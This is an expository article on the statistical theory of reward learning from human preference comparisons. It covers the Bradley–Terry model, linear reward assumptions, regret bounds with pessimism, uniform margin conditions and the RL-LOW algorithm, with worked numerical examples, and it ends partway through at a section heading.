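# Margin conditions and linear reward models in the theory of learning from human preferences

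## Preference data, reward models and what a guarantee promises

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. It is best known for its use in large language models such as ChatGPT. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the basic pipeline into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference data and fit a reward model to them. To provide these data, a person reads a prompt and two candidate responses and marks the better one. Finally, developers optimise the language model against the reward model to steer it towards responses that people would prefer.

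Human judgements are expensive and slow to collect, so developers would benefit from knowing how many they need. Researchers have proved several theorems about this, often using two assumptions. The first is that the quality of a response is a linear function of features the developer already knows. The second is that the best response to every prompt beats all the others by at least some fixed margin. Both simplify the mathematics, but it is not obvious that either is true of people's preferences about text.

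### Collecting comparisons

Theorists usually have in mind InstructGPT, a set of models that OpenAI built shortly before ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt from best to worst. Ranking four responses gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so the 33,000 training prompts would yield roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs.

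The pairs from one ranking are strongly correlated. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, this correlation caused the reward model to overfit in a single pass, so they switched to treating all the pairs from a prompt as one training example. In a theorem about "n comparisons", n usually counts independent judgements, so the raw number of pairs is too large a value for n.

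Labellers often rate how strongly they prefer one response to another, for instance on a five-point or eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". According to Lambert, the most common practice is to discard the strength and keep only which response was chosen and which was rejected. Language models now produce some of the labels. In academic studies, this synthetic preference data performs comparably to human data, but the leading laboratories still treat human data as a competitive advantage.

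The survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates offline RLHF, where the developer has only a fixed dataset, from online RLHF, where the developer can choose new comparisons during training. The definitions below suit the offline case, which is simpler.

### The Bradley–Terry model

A pile of chosen and rejected responses contains no numbers. To get numbers out of it, nearly everyone uses a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 for ranking items by pairwise contests. Each response y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y), a number for how good it is. (Papers in this field often call the prompt a state or context and the response an action.) Nobody observes the reward. People observe choices, and the assumption is that a labeller prefers y to y′ with probability

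σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ equals one half when the two rewards are equal and rises towards 1 as the first increases relative to the second. The first reward minus the second is the logarithm of the odds that the labeller picks the first response.

Take a single prompt with three responses, A, B and C, whose rewards are 2, 1.5 and 0.

| Pair | Difference in reward | Probability that a labeller prefers the first |
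|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.5 | σ(0.5) = 0.62 |
| A and C | 2 | σ(2) = 0.88 |
| B and C | 1.5 | σ(1.5) = 0.82 |

Although A is better than B, a labeller picks B 38% of the time. Two labellers who judge independently from these rewards would agree about A and B only 53% of the time, and about A and C 79% of the time. For comparison, the InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Disagreement alone is therefore not evidence against the model, because the model already includes noise in the labels.

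The model rules out some patterns of preference. Log odds add up along a chain (0.5 + 1.5 = 2), so the first and last probabilities in the table determine the middle one, 0.88. If a population preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of rewards would fit.

Adding 10 to every reward gives 12, 11.5 and 10. The differences are still 0.5, 2 and 1.5, so the three probabilities don't change, and both sets of rewards fit any comparison data equally well. The zero point is therefore a convention. Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the demonstrations their labellers had written scored zero on average. Since labellers only compare responses to the same prompt, adding a different constant on each prompt would not affect the data either. Doubling all the rewards does change the predictions, since A then beats B with probability σ(1) = 0.73. A reward difference of 1 always means odds of about 2.7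 to 1, and every "gap" or "margin" below is in those units.

### Fitting the reward model and using it

Developers fit the model by maximum likelihood, which means looking for the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. In practice they minimise the average, over the dataset, of

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

With the rewards in the example, a labeller who picks A over B adds 0.47 to this sum and one who picks B over A adds 0.97. Suppose 100 labellers compare A with B and 62 choose A. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the difference in reward is then log(62/38) = 0.49, close to the true difference of 0.5. If 55 had chosen A, which can easily happen by chance, the estimate would have been log(55/45) = 0.20.

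Developers use the fitted reward model in two main ways. In best-of-N sampling, the language model generates N responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest estimated reward, leaving the language model unchanged. The other way is reinforcement learning, which changes the language model so that it produces high-reward responses more often. Ouyang and colleagues did this with an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation), and subtracted from the reward a penalty for moving away from the model they had started with. Theorists write this as the KL-regularised objective, which is expected reward minus a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty is needed because the reward model is an estimate, and optimising it too strongly favours responses whose reward it overestimates.

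Many of the theorems reduce all this to choosing the response with the highest estimated reward for each prompt.

### Features and linear rewards

In the example, each response has its own separate reward, so comparing A with B gives no information about other prompts. A language model constantly receives new prompts, so learning from comparisons requires some way to relate rewards across prompts.

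In the theory, a feature map φ(x, y) turns a prompt x and a response y into a vector of d numbers. The linear reward model defines the reward r(x, y) as the inner product of φ(x, y) with a vector θ of d weights, which is the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. The developer knows φ, which stays fixed, and has to learn only θ.

Suppose there are two features, correctness and brevity, each with weight 1. If A has features (1, 1), B has (1, 0.5) and C has (0, 0), their rewards are 2, 1.5 and 0, as before. But now a response to a different prompt also has a reward, which is 1 if its features are (0, 1), even though nobody has compared it with anything.

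With a linear reward, the Bradley–Terry probability depends on θ only through φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′), so maximum likelihood becomes logistic regression on feature differences, a well-understood problem. But the features of A and B differ by (0, 0.5), so even a million comparisons of A with B would give information about the weight on brevity but not the weight on correctness. Theorists use the term coverage for how much the comparisons in the data reveal about the responses the system might choose.

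The linear model is fairly close to how people build reward models. In the default design that Lambert describes, a single linear layer computes the reward from the language model's internal vector at the last token of the response. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, accordingly take φ to be a pre-trained language model with its last layer removed. They add in a footnote that InstructGPT's developers could keep training φ while fitting the reward, but that they hold it fixed to simplify the analysis. The last step is therefore linear almost by construction, but it remains an open question whether a φ fixed before seeing any comparisons is good enough.

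### Regret, the gap and the form of a guarantee

To say how well a method works, one needs a measure of failure. The usual one is regret, the expected reward lost by using the learned choice instead of the best response:

regret = average over prompts x of [ r(x, best response) − r(x, chosen response) ].

Zhu and colleagues call this sub-optimality, while Chen and Tan (2024), in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, call it simple regret. In the example, choosing A has regret 0, choosing B has regret 0.5 and choosing C has regret 2. Regret depends only on which response is chosen, so a reward model that scored the three responses 7, 3 and −4 would have no regret under the pick-the-highest rule, even though its scores would be badly wrong.

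For a given prompt, the gap Δ of a response is the reward of the best response minus its own. B has a gap of 0.5 and C a gap of 2. The gap is the reward lost by picking that response by mistake. It also measures how hard the mistake is to avoid, because when the gap is small, labellers split nearly evenly between that response and the best one.

In this literature, a guarantee is a theorem that gives an upper bound on a method's regret as a function of the number of comparisons, n, under stated assumptions. Some guarantees bound the average regret over possible datasets, while others hold with probability at least 1 − δ, for a δ that the user picks. The bound can also depend on other quantities, such as the number of features d in the bound of order √(d/n) that Zhu and colleagues prove for linear rewards.

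These functions come in two kinds, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose a developer chooses between only A and B by majority vote of n independent labellers, tossing a coin if the vote ties. With 10 labellers, the developer chooses B about 22% of the time, and the expected regret is 0.11. With 100 labellers, those figures fall to 0.7% and 0.003. Ten times the data cuts expected regret more than thirtyfold, and the next tenfold increase cuts it by a larger factor still, because regret falls roughly exponentially in n.

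If nobody knows the gap, the developer may want a bound on expected regret that holds for any gap. Expected regret is small when the gap is large, because the vote is nearly always right, and when the gap is tiny, because a wrong vote loses almost no reward. It is highest in between. With 100 labellers, it peaks at a gap of about 0.15, where it is about 0.034, ten times the figure for a gap of 0.5. With 10,000 labellers, it peaks at a gap of about 0.015, where it is about 0.0034. A hundred times as much data therefore reduces the worst-case regret tenfold, which is the 1/√n rate typical of worst-case bounds.

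The two results are compatible because a worst-case bound allows the gap to shrink as the sample size n grows, while a gap-dependent bound keeps the problem fixed. For the same algorithm, Chen and Tan prove a worst-case bound of order n^(−1/2) and a gap-dependent bound of the form exp(−n/(C·H)), where C is a constant and H is a measure of hardness that grows as gaps shrink. The worst-case bound holds for every n, but the exponential bound holds only once n is large enough. H also depends on the unknown weights θ, so a developer cannot calculate it in advance.

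Chen and Tan consider a finite set of prompts and responses and assume that each prompt has a single best response, so there must be a smallest positive gap between the best response and any other. A language model can receive a practically endless range of prompts, and the gaps may come arbitrarily close to zero. The uniform margin condition rules this out by making an empirical assumption about what people prefer, namely that the gap is at least some fixed positive Δ on every prompt.

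In RLHF, "margin" can also mean a number m that some developers subtract from the difference in reward inside the training loss, giving −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) − m). *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is meant to push the model's scores for the two responses further apart. According to Lambert, Meta used this term for Llama 2 and dropped it for Llama 3. Adding it to the loss does not make the margin condition true.

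One view of theorems that assume a uniform margin, linear rewards, or both is that the assumptions are useful idealisations, wrong in detail but close enough to show which methods work and why. Another is that researchers can weaken the assumptions, for example by allowing prompts with tiny gaps as long as they are rare. The most ambitious view is that researchers can drop the assumptions and still prove something useful, and Chen and Tan themselves cite work by Zhan and colleagues that handles general reward functions.

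## The case for linear rewards

Much of the case for treating linear rewards as a useful idealisation comes from Zhu and colleagues. They assume linear rewards and the Bradley–Terry model but no margin, and prove that a suitable method's regret falls towards zero as the number of comparisons grows. They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. Researchers working on different questions in 2025 and 2026 have kept the assumption of linear rewards, though not always Zhu and colleagues' method of proof.

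### Logistic regression on feature differences

With linear rewards, a labeller comparing two responses prefers the first with probability σ(θ · z), where z is the first response's feature vector minus the second's and the dot is the inner product. Fitting θ is then a logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, and the prompt and responses enter it only through z.

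Comparisons on one prompt therefore help predict preferences on others. In the example with correctness and brevity as features, A and B differ by (0, 0.5). If 62 of 100 labellers prefer A, the estimated difference in reward is 0.49, so the estimated weight on brevity is 0.98. If two responses to a new prompt are equally correct and differ by 1 in brevity, the fitted model predicts that a labeller will choose the briefer one with probability σ(0.98) = 0.73, even though nobody has compared them.

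A model with no sharing between prompts is a special case of the linear model in which each prompt–response pair has its own feature, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others. With 1,000 prompts and ten responses to each, d is then 10,000, and it grows with every response added. If ten shared features are enough to describe the rewards, d is 10 however many responses there are. The bounds below depend on d/n, so sharing features would cut the number of comparisons needed by a factor of about 1,000, other things being equal.

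Zhu and colleagues also assume that every feature vector has length at most L, that θ has length at most B, and that the weights in θ sum to zero. When each response has its own feature, the sum condition fixes the arbitrary zero point of the reward. In other cases it restricts the model little, because one can add a feature that is always zero and choose its weight to bring the sum to zero.

### How accurate the fitted weights are

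Let Σ be the average of the matrix zzᵀ over the n comparisons. Zhu and colleagues call it the data covariance, and they use it to measure the error u = θ̂ − θ in the fitted weights θ̂:

‖u‖_Σ = √(uᵀΣu).

The square of this quantity is the average of (u · z)² over the dataset, so the quantity is the root-mean-square error in the predicted reward differences over the pairs that people compared. It is zero if the error in the weights doesn't change the predicted difference for any of those pairs.

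Their central lemma bounds this error for maximum likelihood. For any λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ‖_(Σ+λI) ≤ f, where f = C · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² ).

Here C is a constant that doesn't depend on the problem and I is the identity matrix. The user picks λ, a small number that makes it possible to invert Σ + λI even if the data leave some directions untouched. If λ is proportional to d/n, the whole bound is of order √(d/n). The constant γ is the smallest slope of σ over the possible differences in reward, and it shrinks quickly as rewards spread out. (The lemma as printed computes γ for differences up to LB. The proof uses 2LB, which is right, because two vectors of length L can differ by 2L.)

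The proof bounds the error in the estimated weights using the curvature of the training loss and the noise in the labels. The loss has curvature of at least γ‖u‖²_Σ in each direction u from its minimum, so it determines the weights in any direction where the comparisons vary. If labellers chose each response in exact proportion to its probability, the gradient of the loss would be zero at the true θ. Because their choices are random, the gradient there is an average of n independent errors, with size about √(d/n). The distance from the true θ to the minimum is roughly the size of this gradient divided by the curvature, which gives √(d/n)/γ.

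### An accurate fit that leads to a bad choice

One might expect a small error to make it safe to pick the response with the highest estimated reward. Zhu and colleagues show that it doesn't, using a single prompt with four responses and two features, p and q. The true weight on p is −1 and the true weight on q is 0.1. (A third feature, which is always zero, has weight 0.9 to make the weights sum to zero.)

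| Response | p | q | True reward | Estimated reward after one misleading label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1.36 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The dataset consists of n − 1 comparisons of response 1 with response 2 and a single comparison of response 2 with response 3. Response 2 is worse than response 3, but a labeller still prefers it with probability σ(−1) = 0.27. When that happens, the only evidence about the weight on p points the wrong way, so maximum likelihood makes the weight as large as the limit on the length of θ (B = 2 in this example) allows. The last column of the table shows the resulting estimates when n is large and the weight on q is close to its true value. The developer picks response 1 and has a regret of 1.

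Further comparisons of responses 1 and 2 can't correct the mistake, because both have p = 1 and p cancels out of the difference. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the expected regret is at least 0.1 for every n above 1. Their proof covers only n above 500, but the example works for smaller n too, because a positive weight on p is enough to rank response 1 above response 4 and response 2 above response 3. With a lot of data, the expected regret is about 0.27, which is the probability of the misleading label times a regret of 1.

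Yet the fit is accurate in the sense of the lemma. The estimated weight on p is wrong by 2.36, but this error affects only one of the n comparisons. With n = 500, the typical error over the compared pairs is about 0.11, and it tends to zero as n grows.

The dataset is contrived, since p gets one informative comparison however large n becomes. If every direction in feature space received a fixed share of the data, picking the highest estimated reward would work, with regret falling at the rate 1/√n, as Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025) prove in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*. The example matters to the extent that real preference data neglect some features, and a fixed dataset isn't guaranteed to cover them all.

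### Pessimism

The remedy, called pessimism, is to penalise responses in proportion to how little information the data contain about them. Zhu and colleagues apply it to policies, which are rules that assign a response to each prompt. Let φ̄ be the average feature vector of the responses that a policy chooses. The method has four steps.

1. Fit θ̂ by maximum likelihood and compute Σ from the compared pairs.
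2. Form a confidence set, which contains every weight vector within distance f of θ̂. By the lemma, the true θ is in this set with probability at least 1 − δ.
3. For each policy, find the lowest average reward that any weight vector in the set would give it. This comes to θ̂ · (φ̄ − v) − f × (coverage term), where the coverage term is √( (φ̄ − v)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(φ̄ − v) ) and v is a reference vector that the user picks.
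4. Choose the policy for which this value is highest.

The coverage term is large when a policy depends on features that hardly varied in the comparisons. In the four-response example, with n = 500, v = 0 and λ close to zero, the term is 22.4 for responses 1 and 2, 1.0 for response 4 and 0 for response 3.

If the confidence set contains the true weights, the pessimistic value of a response can't exceed its true reward. Responses 1 and 2 then score at most −0.9 and −1, however inflated their estimates are. Response 3 scores 0 because all its features are zero, so the developer picks either response 3 or response 4 and loses at most 0.1. As n grows, f shrinks and the penalty on response 4 disappears, so the developer picks it. Zhu and colleagues give a bound of order log(1/δ)/√n for this example.

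The general proof follows the same lines. The true value of the chosen policy is at least its pessimistic value. That in turn is at least the pessimistic value of the best policy, since otherwise the method would have chosen the best policy instead. Regret therefore can't exceed the amount by which the method undervalues the best policy, and this is at most twice f times that policy's coverage term. Absorbing the 2 into the constant, the theorem is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

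regret ≤ C · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² ) · (coverage term of the best policy).

This bound doesn't depend on the gap, so it holds however close other responses come to the best one. With pessimism, the data need to be informative only about good responses. Picking the response with the highest estimate, by contrast, can go wrong on any response whose reward the model might overestimate, which for a language model includes a great deal of strange text. The theorem also holds with any other policy in place of the best, so even if the data aren't informative about the very best responses, the method does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover.

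Zhu and colleagues simulated the four-response example with n between 10 and 500, running 100 trials at each size. The error in the weights, measured as in the lemma, fell as n grew. The regret from pessimism fell towards zero, but the regret from picking the highest estimate did not. Both methods used the same fitted weights and differed only in how they chose a response. Since Zhu and colleagues designed the example to defeat maximum likelihood, the simulation confirms the algebra but does not show how often the problem arises in practice.

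As practical evidence, Zhu and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in which the true reward rose at first and then fell as the researchers optimised a policy against a learned reward model. When the reward model is a large neural network, a developer can't carry out step 3 exactly. Zhu and colleagues suggest that InstructGPT's penalty for moving away from the starting model has a similar effect, because it keeps the policy close to responses like those in the data. This gives a theoretical reason for the penalty, although the theorem doesn't cover it.

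### Why only differences need coverage

Without the reference vector v, the theorem can be useless. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with one prompt and two responses, whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Every comparison has the feature difference (0, 1) or its negative, so the data covariance Σ has a 1 in its bottom-right corner and zeros elsewhere. The data contain no information about the weight on the feature that both responses share.

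Suppose the response with features (1, 1) is the better one. With v = 0, its coverage term is √(1/λ + 1/(1 + λ)), which is about 10 when λ = 0.01 and about 100 when λ = 0.0001. If v is instead the other response's feature vector, (1, 0), then the vector that needs covering is (0, 1), and the coverage term is just below 1 for both values of λ.

The problem is unchanged because the shared feature adds the same amount to both rewards. Its weight can't affect which response is better, so we don't need to know it. Subtracting v removes the feature from the calculation. In general, the data have to cover the difference between the best policy's features and some reference point, rather than the features themselves.

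As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues recommend setting v to the most common feature vector in the data. Zhou and colleagues object that this is only a heuristic and that a poor choice can ruin the guarantee. The bound shrinks at the rate 1/√n only if λ is of order 1/n. But in the two-response example with v = 0, the coverage term then grows in proportion to √n, so the bound as a whole never approaches zero. Zhou and colleagues instead replace v with the average features of a reference policy, which they choose by measuring how much the data vary in the directions that separate it from the policy one hopes to match. The explicit bound they derive this way has an extra factor of √d.

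### No method can do much better

Zhu and colleagues prove a lower bound showing that no method can improve on the √(d/n) rate in the worst case. It applies to the class of problems in which the coverage term of the best policy, with v = 0, is at most Λ. If Λ is at least 2, d is greater than 6 and n is large enough, there is a feature map for which every method has regret of at least order Λ√(d/n) on some problem in this class. The upper bound for pessimism depends on Λ, d and n in the same way, so the two bounds differ only by constants if γ is treated as a constant.

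Their construction has d/3 prompts with three responses each. For each prompt, the rewards of two of the responses differ by a small amount Δ. The data contain many comparisons involving one of these two and few involving the other, which may be either better or worse. To tell which, a method needs on the order of 1/Δ² comparisons involving the rarely compared response. Zhu and colleagues set Δ to Λ√(d/(3n)), so each prompt has about 2/Δ² such comparisons. With so few, any method will make mistakes on a substantial fraction of the prompts, and each mistake lowers the reward by Δ.

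In this construction, Δ shrinks as n grows. If every gap had to exceed a fixed positive number, the construction would fail for large enough n. Linearity alone therefore can't give a worst-case rate faster than 1/√n, but adding a margin might.

### Rankings and sequences

The pairs that OpenAI extracted from each InstructGPT ranking aren't independent, so the lemma for single comparisons doesn't apply to them directly. Zhu and colleagues analyse this case with the Plackett–Luce model, in which the labeller chooses the best of K responses, each with probability proportional to e^reward, then chooses from the remainder in the same way until all are ranked. They prove that fitting the split pairs still gives an error of order √(d/n), where n now counts rankings.

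The alternative, maximising the probability of each full ranking, makes better use of the data when n is large because it is true maximum likelihood for the model. In simulations with three random features and rankings of four or nine responses, fitting full rankings gave a smaller error, and the advantage was greater with nine responses. If labellers behave as the Plackett–Luce model assumes, OpenAI's shortcut is therefore sound but somewhat wasteful of data.

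The same approach extends to comparisons of whole sequences of actions. If the reward of each action is linear in its features, the total reward is linear in the summed features, so z becomes the difference between two sums. Zhu and colleagues also apply the approach to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from a person's behaviour instead of their comparisons. The bound for that case is weaker because it grows with the number of sequences the person could have chosen.

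### Reasons for assuming linearity

Zhu and colleagues justify linear rewards mainly by pointing out that reward models commonly end in a linear layer on top of a pre-trained network. They note in a footnote that InstructGPT's developers could train the rest of the network too. This matters because the confidence set in step 2 measures distance using Σ, which is made of feature differences. If the features change during training, so does Σ, and the number of unknowns becomes the number of parameters being trained instead of d. Zhu and colleagues leave open how to build a valid confidence set for features that change slowly.

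Their other reason is mathematical. In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues allow the reward to be a nonlinear function of θ, and the error bound gains a term that depends on how sharply the reward curves as θ changes. This term is zero for linear rewards. For other rewards it does not shrink as n grows, and they did not find a way to make it vanish. Their argument therefore relies heavily on linearity, though the extra term may be a weakness of the proof, since they also show that with unlimited data the true θ minimises the loss even when rewards are nonlinear.

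Even for fixed features, the bound is a poor guide to how much data to collect. Language models with about seven billion parameters commonly have internal vectors of length 4,096. With that value of d and one comparison for each of InstructGPT's 33,000 training prompts, √(d/n) is 0.35. The bound on regret is this number multiplied by the coverage term, 1/γ and a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. The bound is more useful for comparing methods and showing which quantities matter.

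### Private and corrupted labels

Zhou and colleagues use the linear model to study what happens to alignment when labels are noisy both because labellers hide their true preferences for privacy and because an adversary tampers with the data. With linear rewards, both problems become problems of logistic regression with faulty outcomes.

For privacy, they use randomised response, a survey technique from the 1960s. Each labeller's choice goes into the dataset unchanged with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and reversed otherwise, so a smaller ε gives more privacy. With ε = 1, about 73% of the labels are genuine. The developer knows the rate of reversal and can correct for it by shifting and rescaling the labels so that they are right on average. This correction amplifies the noise, and the √(d/n) term in the bound grows by a factor of

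c(ε) = (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1).

For ε = 1 the factor is 2.2, so the developer needs about 4.7 times as much data for the same guarantee. For ε = 0.1 it is 20, which means 400 times as much data.

The adversary can inspect the dataset and then replace up to a fraction α of the labels with any it chooses. This adds a term proportional to √α, which more data doesn't remove. The term is √α if the adversary acts before the privacy step and c(ε)√α if it acts afterwards, because the developer's correction rescales every label, including false ones that never went through the random reversal. With α = 1% and ε = 1, the term is 0.10 in the first case and 0.22 in the second, before constants.

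Because the analysis reduces the problem to estimating θ, it also applies to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. Zhou and colleagues assume that the log-probability of each response is linear in its features, apart from a normalising constant, so the labels follow a logistic regression on the same feature differences. The bound for DPO requires data that cover every policy in the class, whereas pessimistic RLHF needs data that cover only one good policy.

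They say they assume linearity for the sake of the analysis, and they hope the results will serve as benchmarks for more general models. To check the theory, they trained GPT-2 Large, a small language model from 2019, on part of a set of 1,697 synthetic preferences about financial decisions. A version of DPO with the label correction did better when the corruption came before the privacy step than when it came after, and the difference grew as ε fell, in line with the theory. The support is modest, partly because the experiment corrupted labels at random instead of using a clever adversary. Corrupting the labels after the privacy step also left more of them wrong in the final dataset, as they point out, and that alone should make the results worse.

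### Training the policy on new prompts

Zhu and colleagues assume that the developer can find the highest-value policy exactly. In practice, developers train the policy step by step on a limited set of prompts and hope it does well on others. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) study this stage in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*. They keep the linear reward and maximise the KL-regularised objective, but they assume that the developer can observe the true reward of any response to a training prompt. Their analysis therefore uses no comparisons, and n in their theorems is the number of prompts.

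Linearity gives a simple formula for the direction in which training moves the weights: V(θ − θ̂), where θ is the true weight vector, θ̂ is the current one and V measures how much the features vary among the policy's responses. If V has full rank, meaning that the features vary in every direction, training can settle only at the true weights. If the average of V over all possible prompts also has full rank, a number of prompts roughly proportional to d is enough to recover θ exactly with high probability. Exact recovery is possible only because the rewards contain no noise.

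Li and colleagues consider this case unrealistic, since prompts in practice aren't diverse enough to cover every direction. Their main theorem assumes that any feature vector the policy might encounter lies almost entirely in directions that the training prompts cover, with a remainder that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. The shortfall in the objective is then of order 1/√n, apart from logarithmic factors. This rate does not include d, but the dimension may still affect a constant that depends on how unevenly the training prompts cover the directions. In simulations with 24 and 32 features, the shortfall fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

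The result extends to gradient ascent, where T training steps add an error of order T^(−1/4), and to stochastic gradient ascent, which uses one prompt at a time and adds an error of order T^(−1/8). To reduce these errors to order 1/√n, the bounds require n² steps for gradient ascent and n⁴ for the stochastic version. With 1,000 prompts, n⁴ is a trillion, so the stochastic bound is far too pessimistic to describe real training runs.

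Li and colleagues take the rewards as given, so their theorem doesn't account for mistakes in a reward model learned from comparisons. They warn that the bounds may miss risks that arise when human preferences are complex and nonlinear, and that developers who rely on the bounds in safety-critical uses could underestimate alignment errors.

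## The case for a uniform margin

Zhu and colleagues' lower bound for linear rewards relies on a gap between the rewards of the two best responses that shrinks as the dataset grows. If the gap stays the same size, there are eventually enough comparisons to tell the two responses apart, and from then on mistakes quickly become rare. A worst-case bound doesn't reflect this, so it can greatly overstate how much data a developer needs.

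### Why small errors do no harm

Suppose the best response to a prompt has a reward Δ higher than another response's. A developer who picks the response with the highest estimated reward can choose the other one only if its estimate is at least as high, which requires an error of at least Δ in the estimated difference between the two. With any smaller error, the best response stays ahead and the developer loses no reward.

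Because the estimate averages over many independent labels, the probability of an error larger than some fixed amount shrinks much faster than the typical error, which shrinks slowly, at the rate 1/√n. For an error of Δ, that probability is at most about exp(−cnΔ²), where c is a constant, so expected regret also falls exponentially. The margin doesn't make the fitted rewards more accurate, but it prevents most of the remaining error from affecting the choice.

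With linear rewards, this argument can cover any number of prompts at once. If every feature vector has length at most 1, two of them differ by at most 2, so an error of size e in the fitted weights changes any estimated difference in reward by at most 2e. Once e is below Δ/2, the developer picks the best response to every prompt, including prompts that no labeller has seen. Without a uniform margin, some prompt might have a reward gap smaller than the error, however small the error becomes.

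### Two responses and a majority vote

For a majority vote of n labellers between two responses, the exponential bound is easy to derive from Hoeffding's inequality. Under this inequality, the average of n independent numbers between 0 and 1 falls below its expected value by t or more with probability at most exp(−2nt²).

Count 1 for each labeller who prefers the better response and 0 for each who doesn't. The expected average is σ(Δ), and the vote can go wrong only if the actual average is one half or less. Setting t = σ(Δ) − 1/2 gives

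probability of a wrong choice ≤ exp(−2n(σ(Δ) − 1/2)²).

| Gap | Probability that a labeller prefers the better response | Comparisons for a 0.1% chance of error | Comparisons for a 0.0001% chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 65 | 130 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 230 | 460 |
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 5,500 | 11,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.5025 | 550,000 | 1,100,000 |

Doubling the number of comparisons makes errors a thousand times rarer, but a gap ten times smaller requires up to a hundred times as many comparisons. This is because σ(Δ) − 1/2 is close to Δ/4 for small gaps, which makes the exponent about −nΔ²/8. Hoeffding's inequality is somewhat conservative. The exact binomial probabilities give about 40 comparisons instead of 65 for a gap of 1, and about 3,800 instead of 5,500 for a gap of 0.1.

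With few comparisons, the exponential bound is less useful than the worst-case bound. For a gap of 0.1 and 100 labellers, the exponential bound gives an error probability of at most 88%, and so an expected regret of at most 0.088. The worst-case bound on expected regret is tighter, at about 0.034, even though it holds for any gap. For a gap of 0.1, the exponential bound becomes tighter at about 2,100 comparisons.

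### What the comparisons have to cover

Chen and Tan extend this reasoning to many prompts and responses with linear rewards. They assume that each prompt has a unique best response and that the developer knows a number L such that every reward lies between −L and L. Each pair of responses makes up a fixed share of the dataset as n grows.

They also need the data to meet the span condition, which requires the feature difference between any two responses to the same prompt to be a weighted sum of feature differences between responses that labellers did compare. A response can then be ranked against the best one even if labellers never compared the two.

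The example with correctness and brevity as features shows what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose labellers compare only A, with features (1, 1), and B, with features (1, 0.5). Changing the weights from (1, 1) to (−3, 1) leaves A ahead of B by 0.5, so the labels follow the same distribution. But the rewards of A, B and C become −2, −2.5 and 0, so C is best by 2. No method can tell the two cases apart from these labels, and whichever response it picks, its regrets in the two cases add up to at least 2.

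Chen and Tan prove that this always happens when the span condition fails. A second weight vector then fits the data equally well but ranks some other response above the first vector's best response, so no method's regret can tend to zero under both vectors.

The span condition requires more of the data than pessimism does. A pessimistic method could use the comparisons of A with B to choose A, which is correct under the first set of weights but would lose 2 under the second. The bound that Zhu and colleagues prove permits this loss because the data don't cover C. The exponential guarantee doesn't permit it, so the data must be informative about bad responses as well as good ones.

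### The RL-LOW algorithm

Chen and Tan call their method RL-LOW, short for "reinforcement learning with locally optimal weights". It has five steps.

1. For each pair that labellers compared, compute the success rate, which is the fraction of comparisons that the first response won.
2. Clip the success rate to lie between 1/(1 + e^(2L)) and e^(2L)/(1 + e^(2L)). Two rewards between −L and L can't differ by more than 2L, so the true probability must lie in this range. Clipping also prevents infinite estimates when one response wins every time.
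3. Take the log-odds of the clipped rate, log(rate/(1 − rate)). Under the Bradley–Terry model, this estimates the difference in reward.
4. For any two responses to the same prompt, write their feature difference as a weighted sum of the compared feature differences. Where there are several ways to do this, choose the weights w that minimise the sum of w²/N, where N is each pair's share of the dataset. Apply the same weights to the log-odds to estimate the difference in reward.
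5. For each prompt, choose the response whose estimated reward is at least as high as that of every other.

The sum in step 4 measures the noise in the estimate, since log-odds based on few comparisons are unreliable and large weights amplify their error. The weights are "locally" optimal because the algorithm chooses them separately for each pair it ranks. They all follow the same formula, however, so the method is equivalent to a least-squares regression of log-odds on feature differences, with each pair weighted by its number of comparisons. The estimates for A over B and B over C therefore sum to the estimate for A over C, and step 5 always has a solution.

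Suppose three responses to a prompt have rewards 1, 0.5 and 0. Labellers compare the first with the second 20 times and the second with the third 20 times. By chance, 9 of 20 prefer the first to the second, while 14 of 20 prefer the second to the third. The observed log-odds are −0.20 and 0.85.

If the two feature differences are linearly independent, the second set of labels gives no information about the first pair. RL-LOW estimates that the second response is better than the first by 0.20 and wrongly chooses the second. But if the reward depends on a single feature, with values 1, 0.5 and 0, both sets of labels measure the same difference. RL-LOW averages the log-odds, estimates that the first response is better by 0.32, and chooses correctly.

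RL-LOW doesn't subtract a penalty for uncertainty. Chen and Tan explain that they couldn't simply adapt the pessimistic method, whose bound can fail with probability δ. For regret to be exponentially small, δ would have to shrink exponentially at the right rate, which depends on the unknown rewards.

### A measure of hardness

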